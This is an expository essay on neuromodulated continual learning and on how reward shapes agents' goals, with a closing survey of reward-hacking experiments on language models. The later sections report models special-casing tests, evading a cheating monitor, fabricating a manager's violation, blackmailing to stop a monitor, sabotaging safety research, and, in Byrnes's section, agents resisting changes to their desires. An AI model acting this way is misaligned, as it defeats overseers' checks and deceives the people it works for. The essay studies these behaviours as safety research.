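Besides catastrophic forgetting, a continual learner faces loss of plasticity, where an ordinary network learns new tasks poorly after many earlier ones. *NeuMoSync* (Razavi Rohani, Khajavi and colleagues, 2026) mainly addresses loss of plasticity. Unlike the two older designs, it needs no separate training on a large set of practice tasks.

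The system has a main network with weights θ and a slower copy with weights φ. After each training step, φ moves 0.1% of the way towards θ. A controller receives the current image and a short description of every neuron, including its position and recent activity. It then produces four numbers per neuron. Two of them, a and b, mix the weights:

weights in use = a × θ + b × φ

The third number sets how the neuron responds to negative input, and the fourth adds a constant to its output. The mixed network makes a prediction, and backpropagation adjusts the main network and the controller together.

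The tasks used handwritten digits from MNIST and small photographs from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. In the random-label tasks, the images had arbitrary labels that changed with every task, so the network could only memorise them. Other tasks swapped the labels of whole classes, scrambled the pixels or introduced new classes. The table compares average accuracy, in per cent, with continual backprop, which resets neurons that are no longer useful, and with ANML.

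| Task | Continual backprop | ANML | NeuMoSync |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels, CIFAR-10 | 38.2 | 14.3 | 64.7 |
| Random labels, MNIST | 36.4 | 12.3 | 58.7 |
| Swapped labels, CIFAR-10 | 90.1 | 30.4 | 92.8 |
| Scrambled pixels, MNIST | 69.2 | 47.2 | 74.4 |
| New classes, CIFAR-100 | 72.4 | 80.1 | 78.7 |
| New classes, Tiny ImageNet | 83.2 | 88.2 | 86.4 |

The other methods that Razavi Rohani and colleagues compared included resetting inactive neurons, changing how neurons respond to input and penalising large changes to weights. NeuMoSync's lead was largest on random labels. ANML did better when tasks introduced new classes, which is close to what it had been prepared to do.

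On random-label CIFAR-10, NeuMoSync learned faster than continual backprop only after experience with earlier tasks. Its average accuracy early in a task was 10.7% when starting from scratch, against 12.1% for continual backprop, and 16.1% after earlier tasks, against 14.2%. The advantage therefore comes from something the network retains between tasks, even though the labels change.

### How much the modulation explains

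Several variants of the system help to locate the source of the gain on random-label CIFAR-10.

| Version | All tasks | Last tenth of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Full NeuMoSync | 64.7 | 69.3 |
| Controller reset after each task | 59.4 | 57.9 |
| Vision transformer with no modulation | 60.4 | 47.2 |
| Slow copy moves 1% per step | 40.0 | 36.6 |
| Only the response to negative input modulated | 23.4 | 24.7 |
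| Only a modulated | 22.5 | 11.5 |

Averaged over all tasks, NeuMoSync outperforms continual backprop by about 27 percentage points. When the controller is reset for every task, the lead is still 21 points, so most of the average gain does not require a controller that accumulates skill. This comparison favors the reset version, which trained for four times as long on each task. Accumulated skill matters more over time, and by the last tenth of tasks it adds at least 11 points.

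An ordinary vision transformer, a standard image classifier, also comes close to NeuMoSync's average accuracy, but its accuracy declines while NeuMoSync's improves. The transformer in NeuMoSync's controller is not essential, because a simpler design that also applied one shared function to every neuron performed about as well. Modulation most clearly helps the network keep learning late in the sequence.

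That contribution depends on how far the slow copy moves at each step, which is set by hand. Raising this from 0.1% of the way to 1% removes nearly all the advantage over continual backprop, and lowering it to 0.01% reduces accuracy to 30.4%, below continual backprop.

The experiments also do not isolate the effect of controlling plasticity. With plain gradient descent, halving *a* halves both the main weights' influence on the prediction and the size of their updates. Removing *a* hurt performance more than removing any other single component, but it removed both effects together. The closest test of a broadcast signal gave all neurons the same *a* and the same *b*. Accuracy fell, most noticeably on the later swapped-label tasks, but did not collapse.

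Razavi Rohani and colleagues suggest that the network adapts fast because the controller can reconfigure it without relearning it, an explanation that has little to do with protecting memories. They found that θ and φ pointed in nearly the same direction, while a and b often had opposite signs. Suppose a neuron has two inputs, with θ = (10, 1) and φ = (10, 0). If a is 1 and b is −0.9, the weights in use are (1, 1). Changing b to −1 makes them (0, 1), which turns them by 45 degrees. If this explanation is right, the slow copy serves partly to offset the other weights.

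NeuMoSync does not prevent forgetting by itself, so the researchers added a store of 4,000 old examples to test retention. On CIFAR-100, average accuracy on earlier tasks was 18.9%, compared with 7.4% for a standard network with the same store. On scrambled digits, NeuMoSync averaged 64% and the standard network 63%.

### One gate for each action

*Cholinergic modulation enables scalable action selection learning in a computational model* (González-Redondo, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) follows the brain more closely than the networks above do, by simulating spiking neurons in the striatum. Each possible action has its own channel, in which D1 neurons promote the action and D2 neurons suppress it.

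When the simulated animal acts, acetylcholine opens a 150-millisecond window for plasticity in that action's channel. Dopamine signaling reward or punishment arrives later and reaches every channel, but only connections that were active in the open channel can change. In terms of the rule proposed for acetylcholine pauses, each channel has its own gate, G, and all channels share the dopamine signal, M.

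In the group's earlier model, which had no such gate, a reward also strengthened connections in channels that had not led to it. One stimulus could then trigger both actions. With the gate, each stimulus came to trigger only its own action.

A harder task presented a relevant stimulus along with up to eight distractors. The model learned in every condition, but more slowly with more distractors. González-Redondo and colleagues did not run this test without the gate, so it does not show how much the gate helped. The gate identifies the action but not the stimulus, because a distractor is active in the same channel at the same time as the relevant stimulus. The model learns to distinguish the relevant stimulus from the distractors over many trials, since distractors accompany rewards for both actions.

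In another test, the researchers swapped the correct actions after 500 trials. The model adapted within about 144 trials on average, and D2 activity rose temporarily as it suppressed the old responses. The model eventually erased the old associations because a separate term in the rule keeps weakening connections. An animal that relearns an old association faster than it learns a new one must have kept something that this model loses.

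The comparison method was Q-learning, a standard algorithm that stores an estimated value for each action in each situation. Q-learning learned faster and reached higher accuracy with 4, 8, 16 and 32 actions, although its lead narrowed as the number of actions grew. The simulation therefore shows only that a local gate and a global signal can work together.

It also assumes that acetylcholine pauses occur only in the chosen action's channel and at the right time for dopamine to take effect. Recordings in rats have found pauses and dopamine prediction errors at different times, so the assumed timing is in doubt as well as the location.

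### Chemical names in software

Some memory systems for language-model agents have components named after neuromodulators. *ZenBrain* (Bering, 2026) describes an engine with channels called dopamine, norepinephrine (noradrenaline), serotonin and acetylcholine. Each channel has a baseline and five-minute bursts, and dopamine and serotonin oppose each other. The engine outputs a learning rate, a tendency to explore, patience before consolidation and attention settings, much like those in Doya's theory.

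According to the corrected version Bering published in October 2026, nothing in the production system uses these outputs. In a simulation that used simplified stand-ins for the components instead of the production code, removing the engine lowered a quality score by 0.1% under mild conditions and by 83% under the harshest.

On 500 questions about long chat histories, the tested version of ZenBrain answered 47.7% correctly, while two systems without a neuroscience basis scored 48.4% and 47.2%. The tested version was a small scoring program rather than the full architecture, so this result does not test the engine either.

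So far, the biology has added little beyond names. Renaming "dopamine" to "learning-rate multiplier" would not change how the software runs. Biology would contribute more if it suggested a constraint that engineers would not otherwise have chosen, such as a separate gate for each action, and if that constraint improved results. A fair test would compare the engine against a baseline of four unnamed parameters tuned with equal effort.

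### Testing what such a network pursues

These five works mostly measure accuracy, forgetting or the amount of reward collected. ANML and NeuMoSync learn from correct labels and receive no reward, so they have no outcome to pursue. Backpropamine's reward tasks and the striatal simulation do reward actions, but counting rewards cannot distinguish a goal from a habit, because an agent that turns left out of habit collects as much reward as one that turns left to get it.

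The striatal simulation would fail a devaluation test because its connections run from stimuli to actions, and no part of it represents which outcome an action brings. If the outcome lost its value while the simulated animal was not acting, no gate would open and no connection would change. A Backpropamine network might pass, because its neurons feed back on one another and could learn to represent outcomes.

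A suitable experiment would put such a network in a maze with two sites, one giving red tokens and the other blue, each worth a reward of 1. The researchers would randomly assign the colours to the sites in every episode, so the network would have to learn which site gave which colour. Some visits would produce no token, so that the network became familiar with unrewarded visits. Then, outside the maze, the network would receive red tokens with a reward of −1 and blue tokens with a reward of 1. In half the episodes, these rewards would be swapped.

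Finally, the researchers would return the network to the maze, with both sites now empty, and record which site it visited first. A network acting from habit would visit each site first in about 50% of episodes, while one pursuing a goal would more often start at the site of the token that had kept its value. Over 400 episodes, chance would rarely move either site's share outside 45 to 55%. The researchers would need to clear the network's activity before the test and hold M at zero during it, so that any preference came from changes already stored in the connections.

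They could then test whether the gate determines what the network pursues. Suppose each reward arrived just before its token appeared, and M stayed at zero from the token's appearance until its trace had faded. The network could still learn that both sites were rewarding, but it could not use gated plasticity to learn which token came from which site. If the neuromodulatory model is right, the network should keep visiting both sites and fail the devaluation test. If the network passed, it must have linked sites with tokens in some other way.

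The outer loop of training makes the test result harder to interpret. If the training episodes included the full devaluation procedure, gradient descent would favour networks that passed, and success would show only that the design is capable of passing. If the tokens' worth never changed during training, training would not favour networks that kept track of it. A compromise would be to change the tokens' worth during training only while the network was collecting them in the maze, and to change it outside the maze only in the test. To pass, the network would have to combine what it learned inside and outside the maze without having been trained to do so, as a rat must in the original test.

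## Arguments about how reward produces goals

An agent that learns from reward could come to want the reward signal itself or the things that usually bring reward. The two kinds of agent behave alike as long as the signal and those things occur together, so they are hard to tell apart in experiments. Much of the debate therefore relies on arguments about how learning changes an agent.

### Reward as a modifier of cognition

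The AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reward changes how an agent thinks without necessarily becoming what it wants. One of his examples is a person who goes out for pizza with friends. The taste of a bite triggers reward in the brain, and learning then strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to the bite, such as the thought that the shop is nearby. Learning strengthens thoughts about reward itself, such as how the pizza would activate the brain's reward circuitry, only if the person had them.

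The rule that engineers use to train networks on reward supports the same conclusion. Reward enters the rule only as a single number that scales the change to every weight, so whether the network comes to pursue reward depends on what its weights were computing when it chose the action. Under this rule, the reward signal is much like the lamp that lights up with every pellet. It always accompanies success, but the agent may end up pursuing something else that also accompanies success.

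Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. Suppose someone trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. The presses strengthen computations that recognise trash, grasp it and carry it. Suppose the robot later learns what the button does. Pressing the button would train the robot to press it again, leaving less time to put away trash, so a robot that wants the trash put away has a reason to leave the button alone. Turner thinks people usually avoid stimulating their own reward circuits because doing so would likewise pull them away from what they already care about.

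A common objection is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, so it should produce agents that want reward. Turner replies that evolution selected for reproductive success without producing animals that aim at it. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects equally for getting reward, reaching the goal and reaching red objects.

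Some reinforcement-learning algorithms provably converge on the policy that earns the most reward, but these proofs don't settle what goals reward produces in real agents either, because they assume far more thorough exploration than any real agent could survive. A person who learned this way would eventually cross the world to take a sufficiently rewarding drug.

Turner did expect agents to develop some weaker desires for reward, as some people do. In 2023 he restricted the claim to policy-gradient methods that do not plan with a model of the world. He also withdrew his statement that these methods strengthen whatever computations came before the reward, because it is not true in general. The methods make certain actions more likely in certain situations, which can involve changes to other computations.

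### Gaming the task or seeking the signal

By 2025 language models were often cheating on programming tasks, and some readers took this as evidence against Turner. He answered in December 2025 that the usual term, "reward hacking", covers two behaviours. In specification gaming, an agent earns reward with a solution its designers did not intend, for example by writing the expected test answers into a program that should compute them. In reward optimization, the agent pursues the reward signal itself, for example by overwriting the code that computes reward so that it always outputs the maximum. Turner considers nearly all the observed cheating to be specification gaming, which his essay had not ruled out.

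The distinction between specification gaming and reward optimization is sometimes unclear. Suppose an agent earns reward for writing fast code and makes the timer report zero. This is specification gaming if the timer counts as an input to the reward function, as a camera would, but it looks like reward optimization if the timer counts as part of the reward function. The agent's own words may not settle the question. A model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do this" might want reward, but it might also be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, imitating text about AI, or pursuing reward as a means to something else.

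Turner also gave up his original argument that a desire for reward would have to form early in reinforcement learning, before other desires took hold, when the agent still had no concept of reward. This is plausible for a child or a simple robot. But developers pretrain language models to predict huge amounts of text, so these models already have the concept of reward when reinforcement learning begins. They may produce thoughts about reward from the start, and training can strengthen those thoughts. The text also contains many stories in which clever AIs chase reward, and a model may imitate them.

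He now thinks reward optimization is more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce it unless developers ask for it. He would accept that he was wrong if experiments showed that a language model, across varied tasks, tries to influence its reward signal and more than 70% of the time chooses a higher signal over completing the task.

### Why training might still favour the signal

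Turner's critics mostly accept that reward is not by definition an agent's goal. They expect training to push agents towards pursuing reward anyway, because it sometimes rewards something other than the task. Suppose that in 2 of every 100 episodes a faulty checker rewards a false report of success and gives nothing for real success. An agent that always does the task gets reward in 98 episodes, while one that works out what will bring reward gets it in all 100. Gradient descent favours the second agent for as long as training continues. An agent that wants only to do the task would then survive only if reward matched the task almost perfectly, or if training never explored the mismatches.

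However, an agent that learned to do the task and exploit that one checker would also earn 100. The argument needs another reason to expect a general desire for reward rather than a collection of special tricks. *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, suggests that training may strengthen a single goal such as reward in more situations because it is useful in every task. If an agent trains equally often on 1,000 kinds of task, a trick that helps with one kind gets a thousandth of the practice, whereas reasoning about what will earn reward could help with all of them.

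*Physics of RL* (2026) explores this idea with a mathematical toy model. Even when reward-seeking reasoning started out rarer, a sufficiently diverse set of tasks made it dominant by the end of training. Each tenfold drop in its starting probability required roughly the same multiplication of task diversity to offset it. Turner had raised the possibility of this effect in 2022, adding that broad training selects just as strongly for agents that simply do the tasks. The toy model shows that the argument is coherent, but not whether real training is diverse enough for reward-seeking reasoning to dominate.

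Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes another reason the starting probability matters, a rich-get-richer effect in which the solution an agent learns depends on the strategies it happens to explore first. If two strategies earn equal rewards and the agent uses one of them 99% of the time, that strategy receives 99 of every 100 rewards. Training may therefore preserve a model's initial habits of honest work, but it may also increase any reasoning about reward that the model starts with.

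In these arguments, training selects motives much as evolution selects traits. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* defends this approach but concedes that it leaves out an agent's reflection on its own motives. Turner's robot relies on such reflection when it declines to press the button.

Other critics object that Turner's claim covers too narrow a class of agents. For example, a Go program that searches through possible moves for the highest predicted score is optimizing that score directly. Some critics also say the claim doesn't apply to people or current language models. Their case is stronger for people, who plan ahead using a model of the world, than for language models, which developers commonly train by policy-gradient methods.

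### Byrnes's two systems

Steve Byrnes's theory of a learning subsystem and a mostly innate steering subsystem deals with agents that plan. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (Byrnes, 2025) describes two kinds of learning that continue throughout a person's life. People learn facts about the world from their senses, and they learn desires from reward, through temporal-difference learning or something similar. For example, a person who hears that the capital of Uganda is Kampala gains a fact but no new desire, while a person who tries a new activity and enjoys it gains a desire to do it again.

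The learned value function influences which plan a person chooses. Reward from the steering subsystem arrives only after the person acts, and it then corrects the value function for next time.

Suppose that taking an addictive drug would give a person a reward of 3, but what the person has heard about addiction gives the plan a value of −5. The person refuses the drug, so no reward arrives and the value stays at −5. A first dose would produce an error of 3 − (−5) = 8. If learning adds half of each error to the value, the value would rise to −1 after the first dose and to +1 after the second, and from then on the person would want the drug. The innate reward function assigns the drug a positive reward, but it cannot change the value of a plan that the person never carries out.

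Byrnes avoids cigarettes for this reason and calls the strategy deliberate incomplete exploration. Some people go further and change the reward to match a value they already hold. For example, a person with alcohol dependence may take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant.

This example supports Turner's view that a learner need not want whatever its reward function favours. But Byrnes puts more weight on what happens when the learner does get the experience. Each reward pulls the value function towards the reward function, including any mistakes in it. He compares this pull to a river flowing to the sea. Engineers can manage the river, but they should expect it to get through gaps in their plans.

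### Too much updating or too little

Byrnes's main concern is a hypothetical AI that learns as the brain does. If its reward includes human approval, enough learning could lead it to force people to approve, perhaps by kidnapping their families. An obvious remedy would be to stop updating its desires at some point but let it keep learning facts.

He thinks a single stopping point is too crude. In ordinary statistics, stopping early works because a model tends to learn the true pattern first and the noise later. But an agent may well learn the wrong desire first. People get annoyed when they catch an agent misleading them, so the agent gets immediate feedback about being caught. It may learn to avoid getting caught before it learns to avoid misleading people, if it ever does.

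Too little updating causes different problems. The agent's final desires depend on chance and the order of its experiences, which makes them hard to predict. Byrnes considers this minor compared with what happens when the agent's knowledge changes but its desires do not. Suppose designers fix "human flourishing" as something the agent wants, and the agent then develops technologies that change human life. Some of the things it associates with flourishing now conflict with others. A person in this position could think it over and consult their social instincts again. An agent without such instincts might form a preference almost at random, or replace the old concept with new ones that it has no feelings about.

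An agent might also keep its current goals by preventing updates. Someone leading a long campaign for nuclear disarmament would refuse a drug that made them content with the world as it is, because the campaign would suffer. Byrnes expects capable agents to resist changes to their desires in the same way, but not always, since people often welcome how their desires change with age. This resistance protects good desires from a faulty reward, but it also makes bad desires harder to correct.

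### Pausing only some updates

Byrnes drew the idea of a more selective approach from human compassion. If a supernatural being offered to destroy a planet of peaceful aliens and give his spouse a bubble tea in exchange, Byrnes would refuse even if nobody would ever find out, and he expects others to feel the same. An AI whose reward depended only on its outward behaviour would get no penalty for accepting, and each undetected harm would teach it that such harms are fine.

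Byrnes has a hypothesis about why people do not usually learn this lesson. Innate circuits in the brainstem respond to signs that another person is present, such as a face, a voice or a touch. While they respond, a separate detector learns to recognise people using the brain's other activity, including thoughts. When no one is present, the detector stops learning but keeps working, so the thought of an absent friend in pain can activate it and trigger the same innate reactions as a friend in the room. These reactions produce real negative reward. The value function learns from it as usual, so plans that would hurt the friend remain unattractive.

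The pause can be written as a gate:

change in D = η × G × (I − D)

D is the detector's response to the thought of the friend, and I is the response of the innate circuits. G is 1 when those circuits detect someone and 0 otherwise. Suppose D starts at 1, η is 0.1, and the friend moves abroad. Without the gate, every thought of the friend in an empty room would train the detector toward 0. D would fall by 10% each time and reach about 0.12 after 20 thoughts, so the person would gradually stop caring about anyone out of sight. With the gate, D stays at 1. Unlike the gates in earlier sections, this one protects part of the system that generates reward, while the agent's other desires keep changing.

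In the simple version, the detector learns only when someone is present. It never gets an example of absence, so it could come to respond to everything. Byrnes says that he has left out details, and the full mechanism would need some way to prevent this. He based the proposal on general principles of neuroscience and learning algorithms, and does not cite an experiment that isolates either the detector or the pause. One reader objected that for much of history people lived alongside slaves and felt little for them. Seeing a person is evidently not enough to produce compassion, and culture may shape it more than the hypothesis allows.

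In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes revised his earlier emphasis on pausing updates. He argued that pausing does not make anyone kind, and that on its own it tends to produce things like phobias. If the idea of a spider triggers fear, and the fear itself counts as confirmation, it may persist even after thousands of encounters with harmless spiders. On his account, people care about the distant aliens because part of their reward depends on how they believe others feel, and the pause only helps keep that reward from fading.

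Byrnes also concedes that the detector could leave out some people, or include teddy bears, so that the agent wastes effort on their welfare. An agent that only wanted others to feel pleasure might strap everyone to a table and drug them, so it would also need something like pride in being honest and respectful. He worries that this kind of honesty may depend on some chance of getting caught, which would disappear if the agent were far more powerful than the people around it. He also thinks that curiosity, another reward that depends on thoughts, makes misalignment worse, so such rewards are not safe in general.

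### Means mistaken for ends

A reward function can also go wrong by rewarding useful steps as well as results. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, prove that in some environments a very small mistake of this kind leads to the worst possible behaviour.

Their example has three states. In the common state, the agent earns nothing, and an attempt to move on succeeds with probability ε. Success takes it to an intermediate step, where it earns −1 for each moment it spends there. From the step it can stay or move to the goal, which pays M and returns it to the common state. The best policy is always to move on, which earns an average of

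ε × (M − 1) / (1 + 2ε)

If M is 20 and ε is 0.01, this is about 0.19 per moment. The agent spends about 98% of its time in the common state and 1% in each of the others.

The step has a low reward but a high value because the goal comes next. The table gives each state's value relative to the common state, and the reward function made by mixing 90% true reward with 10% value.

| State | True reward | Value | Mixed reward |
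|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Step | −1 | 18.6 | 0.96 |
| Goal | 20 | 19.8 | 19.98 |

The mixed reward is still far higher at the goal than at the step. But an agent that always moves on reaches the goal so rarely that its mixed reward averages only about 0.21, while an agent that stays at the step gets 0.96 every moment. An agent that maximises the mixed reward therefore stays at the step for ever, and its true reward averages −1, the lowest possible.

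With these numbers, a mixture containing just over 6% value is enough to cause the failure. If the goal's reward is 200 and ε is 0.001, about 0.6% is enough. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed share of value, however small, causes the failure once the goal's reward is large enough and ε is small enough.

Such mixtures can arise when an AI learns a reward function from people's choices. Someone who chooses vegetables over ice cream may enjoy vegetables, or may dislike them and want to be healthy. A common method shows people pairs of short sequences of events and assumes that people compare only the rewards within each sequence. If they also consider what is likely to happen afterwards, the method mistakes value for reward. When both sequences begin in the same situation and last a single step, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant. In the three-state example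 with ε at 0.01, this complete confusion causes the failure whenever the reward at the goal is more than about 1.01.

Ibarz and colleagues observed something similar in 2018 with an agent that learned a reward function for the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The agent had to climb a ladder to get a key, but it stayed on the top rung indefinitely. Completing the level would have ended the game, while the agent could stand on the rung and keep earning reward from the function it had learned.

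The proof covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues expect their definition of mixing to be too strict for real systems. They identify two features that should make an environment risky: the agent can rarely revisit the most rewarding states, and it can easily remain in unrewarding states that lead to them. Rewarding progress is not always harmful. In 1999 Andrew Ng and colleagues published a method that rewards an agent for getting closer to a goal and penalizes it for moving away, so that it cannot gain by going in circles.

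Brains may contain similar mixtures, since the innate rewards for food and play evolved only as means to reproduction. A mistake in the reward function is also harder to correct than a mistake in learned value. When a learned value is wrong, the expected reward fails to arrive, which produces a prediction error. A mistaken reward function produces no such error, because it keeps delivering the reward the agent expects.

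### A signal and something worth pursuing

Marklund and colleagues assume that people have a true reward function, which raises the question of what that function corresponds to in the brain. The philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx (2026) argues in *Evidentialism about Reward* that theorists expect reward to meet two requirements. It has to be simple enough for innate circuits to produce, because it drives learning. It also has to be what the agent is ultimately trying to get.

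If reward is just an innate signal, it can drive learning, but then science and love are only ways of triggering responses to things like food and sex, and the best life would consist of pressing a button that sets off the signal. If reward is instead the achievement of a person's own goals, such as proving a theorem or seeing their children flourish, it is worth pursuing, but people acquire such goals by learning, which already requires something to aim at.

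De Font-Reaulx's solution is to treat the reward signal as evidence of a hidden quantity that the brain aims at, which he calls basic value. The signal carries information about basic value as light on the retina carries information about distance. Temporal-difference learning works as before if the signal is correct on average. Suppose a healthy meal has a basic value of 1 and the signal is equally often 0 or 2. The learned value settles around 1. If sugar adds 1 to every signal, the learned value of a sweetened version settles around 2, and eating more of it doesn't correct the error.

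Information other than reward can change what an agent wants. For example, someone who wants a doughnut may want it less after reading that it contains 600 calories, even before taking a bite. On this account, reward is evidence about what the agent wants, so a rational agent would not stimulate its own reward circuits, because the resulting evidence would be misleading.

The account fits the person who refuses a drug, and it can accommodate the rats that approached a salt lever as soon as they lacked sodium, before any new reward had taught them to. It less easily explains why people who know exactly how cocaine works still take it. An optical illusion also persists after a person understands it, but people can usually stop acting on it. Basic value is also hard to test. De Font-Reaulx defines it by its role in controlling motivation, without claiming that anything in the world corresponds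 to it, so an experimenter would need to measure it separately from the behaviour it is supposed to explain.

### An agent that never stops learning

These theories differ most about an agent that keeps learning from reward while in use. Suppose a cleaning robot learns from a camera that scores how clean the floor looks, and the robot already has the goal of making the floor clean. It then accidentally drags a rug over some dirt, and the score goes up.

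If Turner's reasoning about the button carries over, a robot that understands its own training would avoid repeating the accident, because more such rewards would change what it wants. Its desire for a clean floor could then last indefinitely. But according to the argument from selection, training favours covering dirt over removing it each time the rug raises the score. A robot that had come to seek high scores might also have found the trick without an accident. How far the robot has shifted towards covering dirt depends on when someone examines it. A reader of *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* pointed out that if selection continues throughout an AI's deployment, a prediction about its motives has to specify a time.

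Byrnes agrees with Turner that the robot might protect its desires, but expects experience to shift any desires it doesn't protect towards the camera's faults. Even so, in 2026 he leaned towards letting updates continue, because frozen desires would lose their meaning as the robot learned more, and people already live with changing desires. He would rely on the agent's own foresight to preserve the values that matter most to it.

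De Font-Reaulx's theory implies that a robot that understood the camera's fault would discount the higher score, as a person discounts an illusion. If the robot never discovered the fault, it would settle on the wrong value however long it learned. More experience would not help the agent in Marklund and colleagues' example either, because that agent fails by maximising its reward function perfectly.

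For Turner, Byrnes and de Font-Reaulx, then, the goals an agent ends up with depend a good deal on whether it recognises a misleading reward before that reward changes what it wants. It might have little time to do so, because a robot that learned as much from each rare reward as Burke and colleagues' mice did could come to value the rug after a few accidents.

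## Experiments on what reward training teaches language models

The cleaning robot with the faulty camera is hypothetical, but developers often train language models with imperfect checkers. In a typical task, a model must write a program that passes a set of tests. It writes some reasoning and then an answer, a checker scores the result, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring text more likely. Researchers can read what the model wrote before each reward, then test the model after training to see which effects lasted.

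### Honest answers with suspicious reasoning

Azarbal and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, asked whether a model could learn to cheat from training that kept only honest answers. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, simple programming problems with a few test cases, one of which was wrong. A correct program would fail that test, so to pass them all the model had to special-case its program by making it return the expected wrong output for that one input.

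The researchers produced training examples with a prompt that told the model to pass the tests, even by special-casing, or get no reward. The model cheated 28% of the time with this prompt. The researchers sampled ten answers to each problem, selected honest ones, and had a language model filter out remaining cheats. They then checked the results by hand and caught two or three more, which left 146 honest examples.

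They then trained GPT-4o-mini further on these examples, either keeping the cheating prompt in front of each one or removing it. On new problems of the same kind, the model trained with the prompt cheated less than the original model, while the one trained without it cheated significantly more. The latter cheated nearly as much as a model trained only on cheats with the prompt in place, but the comparison is not quite fair because that model had learned to cheat when told to.

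The answers were honest, but much of the reasoning before them was about the tests. Half of the examples mentioned test cases, 32% included a stated intention to pass them, and 20% included a remark that one was wrong. In one example, the task was to find the smallest of three numbers, and a test gave 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0. The reasoning discussed adding a condition to work around the error, but the program the model then wrote was correct.

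The filter acted as a gate. It set M to 1 for an honest example and 0 for a cheat, and the text of the example determined the direction of the change. Training raises the log-probability of the whole text, which is a sum:

log p(text) = log p(reasoning) + log p(answer, given the reasoning)

M multiplies both terms, so an honest answer also strengthens the reasoning that came before it.

Removing the prompt matters because an update depends on how likely the model already was to produce the text. For a yes-or-no choice, the push towards yes is y − p, as for the randomly firing neuron in the theory section, where y is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and p is the probability of yes. Suppose the model mentions tests half the time with the prompt and 10% of the time without it. If half the training examples mention tests, the average push towards mentioning them is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 if training keeps the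 prompt and 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 if training removes it.

The honest answers push against cheating in proportion to how often the model already cheats. The push is −0.05 for a model that cheats 5% of the time and −0.6 for one that cheats 60% of the time. This would explain why, when Azarbal and colleagues trained other OpenAI models on the same examples without the prompt, cheating rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had started with high rates. In every model, though, removing the prompt led to more cheating than keeping it.

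A model can pick up a trait from text that has no visible connection to that trait, but this mostly happens when the text came from the same base model. Because the effect also transferred to other models, the meaning of the reasoning probably accounts for at least part of it.

Turner, who suggested that perfect labels might still produce bad habits, sees the result as support for his view that reward strengthens the computations that lead to reward. One reader of the post objected that gradient descent makes whatever change most easily raises the text's probability, which may not involve the computation that originally produced the text. Training on the programs without the reasoning would have shown how much the reasoning mattered. Azarbal and colleagues say this effect is almost certainly not why leading models cheat, since it depended on removing a prompt that encouraged cheating.

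The experiment used fixed examples rather than full reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own new attempts. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained a small model with full reinforcement learning and penalised answers that a simple monitor flagged as cheats. Most runs still ended in cheating because the model learned to evade the monitor.

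### From cheating on tests to other misconduct

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported what else models learn when training rewards cheating on coding tasks that have loopholes. According to the summary in *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), models that learned to exploit the loopholes also reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious people and sabotaged research on AI safety, none of which was needed to pass the coding tests.

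MacDiarmid and colleagues found that if the prompt during training described cheating as acceptable, the models still learned to cheat, but the other misconduct did not follow. This method, called inoculation prompting, was the most reliable remedy they tried.

Jose and Stastny reproduced both results with the open-weights model Llama-3.3-70B. They used 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, and a prompt that hinted at ways to cheat, such as ending the program before any test could run. They then put the model in situations unrelated to programming. In one, it worked as a trading assistant and would gain influence if a human manager was caught breaking the rules, so it had an incentive to fabricate a violation. In another, it had information it could use for blackmail to stop a system that would monitor it.

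Misconduct rose as the model learned to cheat during training, and did not rise in runs where it never learned to cheat. When the prompt described cheating as "considered aligned behavior in this case", the model learned to cheat but scored about the same on misconduct as models that had not learned to cheat.

The reward for cheating was the same with and without permission, so the difference must come from what else was active. Suppose two features inside the model make cheating more likely. One represents an assistant that disregards what people want, and the other an assistant that does what its prompt allows. The weights of the active features add to a score, which determines the probability of cheating:

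p = 1 / (1 + exp(−score))

Without permission, only the first feature is active. If the model initially cheats 10% of the time, its score is −2.2, and the score must rise to 4.6 for it to cheat 99% of the time. Training therefore adds 6.8 to the first feature's weight. With permission, the model might initially cheat 80% of the time, a score of 1.4, so the score must rise by only 3.2. Both features are now active and share the increase equally, so the first gains 1.6 instead of 6.8. Other misconduct that depends on disregarding people's wishes would then rise much less. This example shows how the same reward can produce different dispositions, though nobody has shown that Llama contains two such distinct features.

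Permission to cheat seems to work only if it is in the prompt while the model learns to cheat. Jose and Stastny tried to give it beforehand by training the model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented cheating as a useful way to find flaws in tests. The model then spoke favourably of cheating, even when challenged. But after it learned to cheat without permission in the prompt, its misconduct scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had not seen the documents.

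In another case, documents changed what the model learned from reward. After training on about 19,000 documents that linked cheating with judging actions by their consequences, models that learned to cheat also gave more answers based on consequences to ethical questions. Jose and Stastny suggest that documents can add a new association more easily than override an old one, such as the link between cheating and bad character that a model presumably learns from ordinary text. They tested only one model and one set of tasks, and larger collections of documents might work better.

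The benefit of permission is also uncertain. A team at the UK's AI Security Institute found no measurable benefit in the models it tested. The 2026 paper *Conditional misalignment* argues that common remedies can hide misconduct until something in the context triggers it, so a model may pass a test and still misbehave elsewhere.

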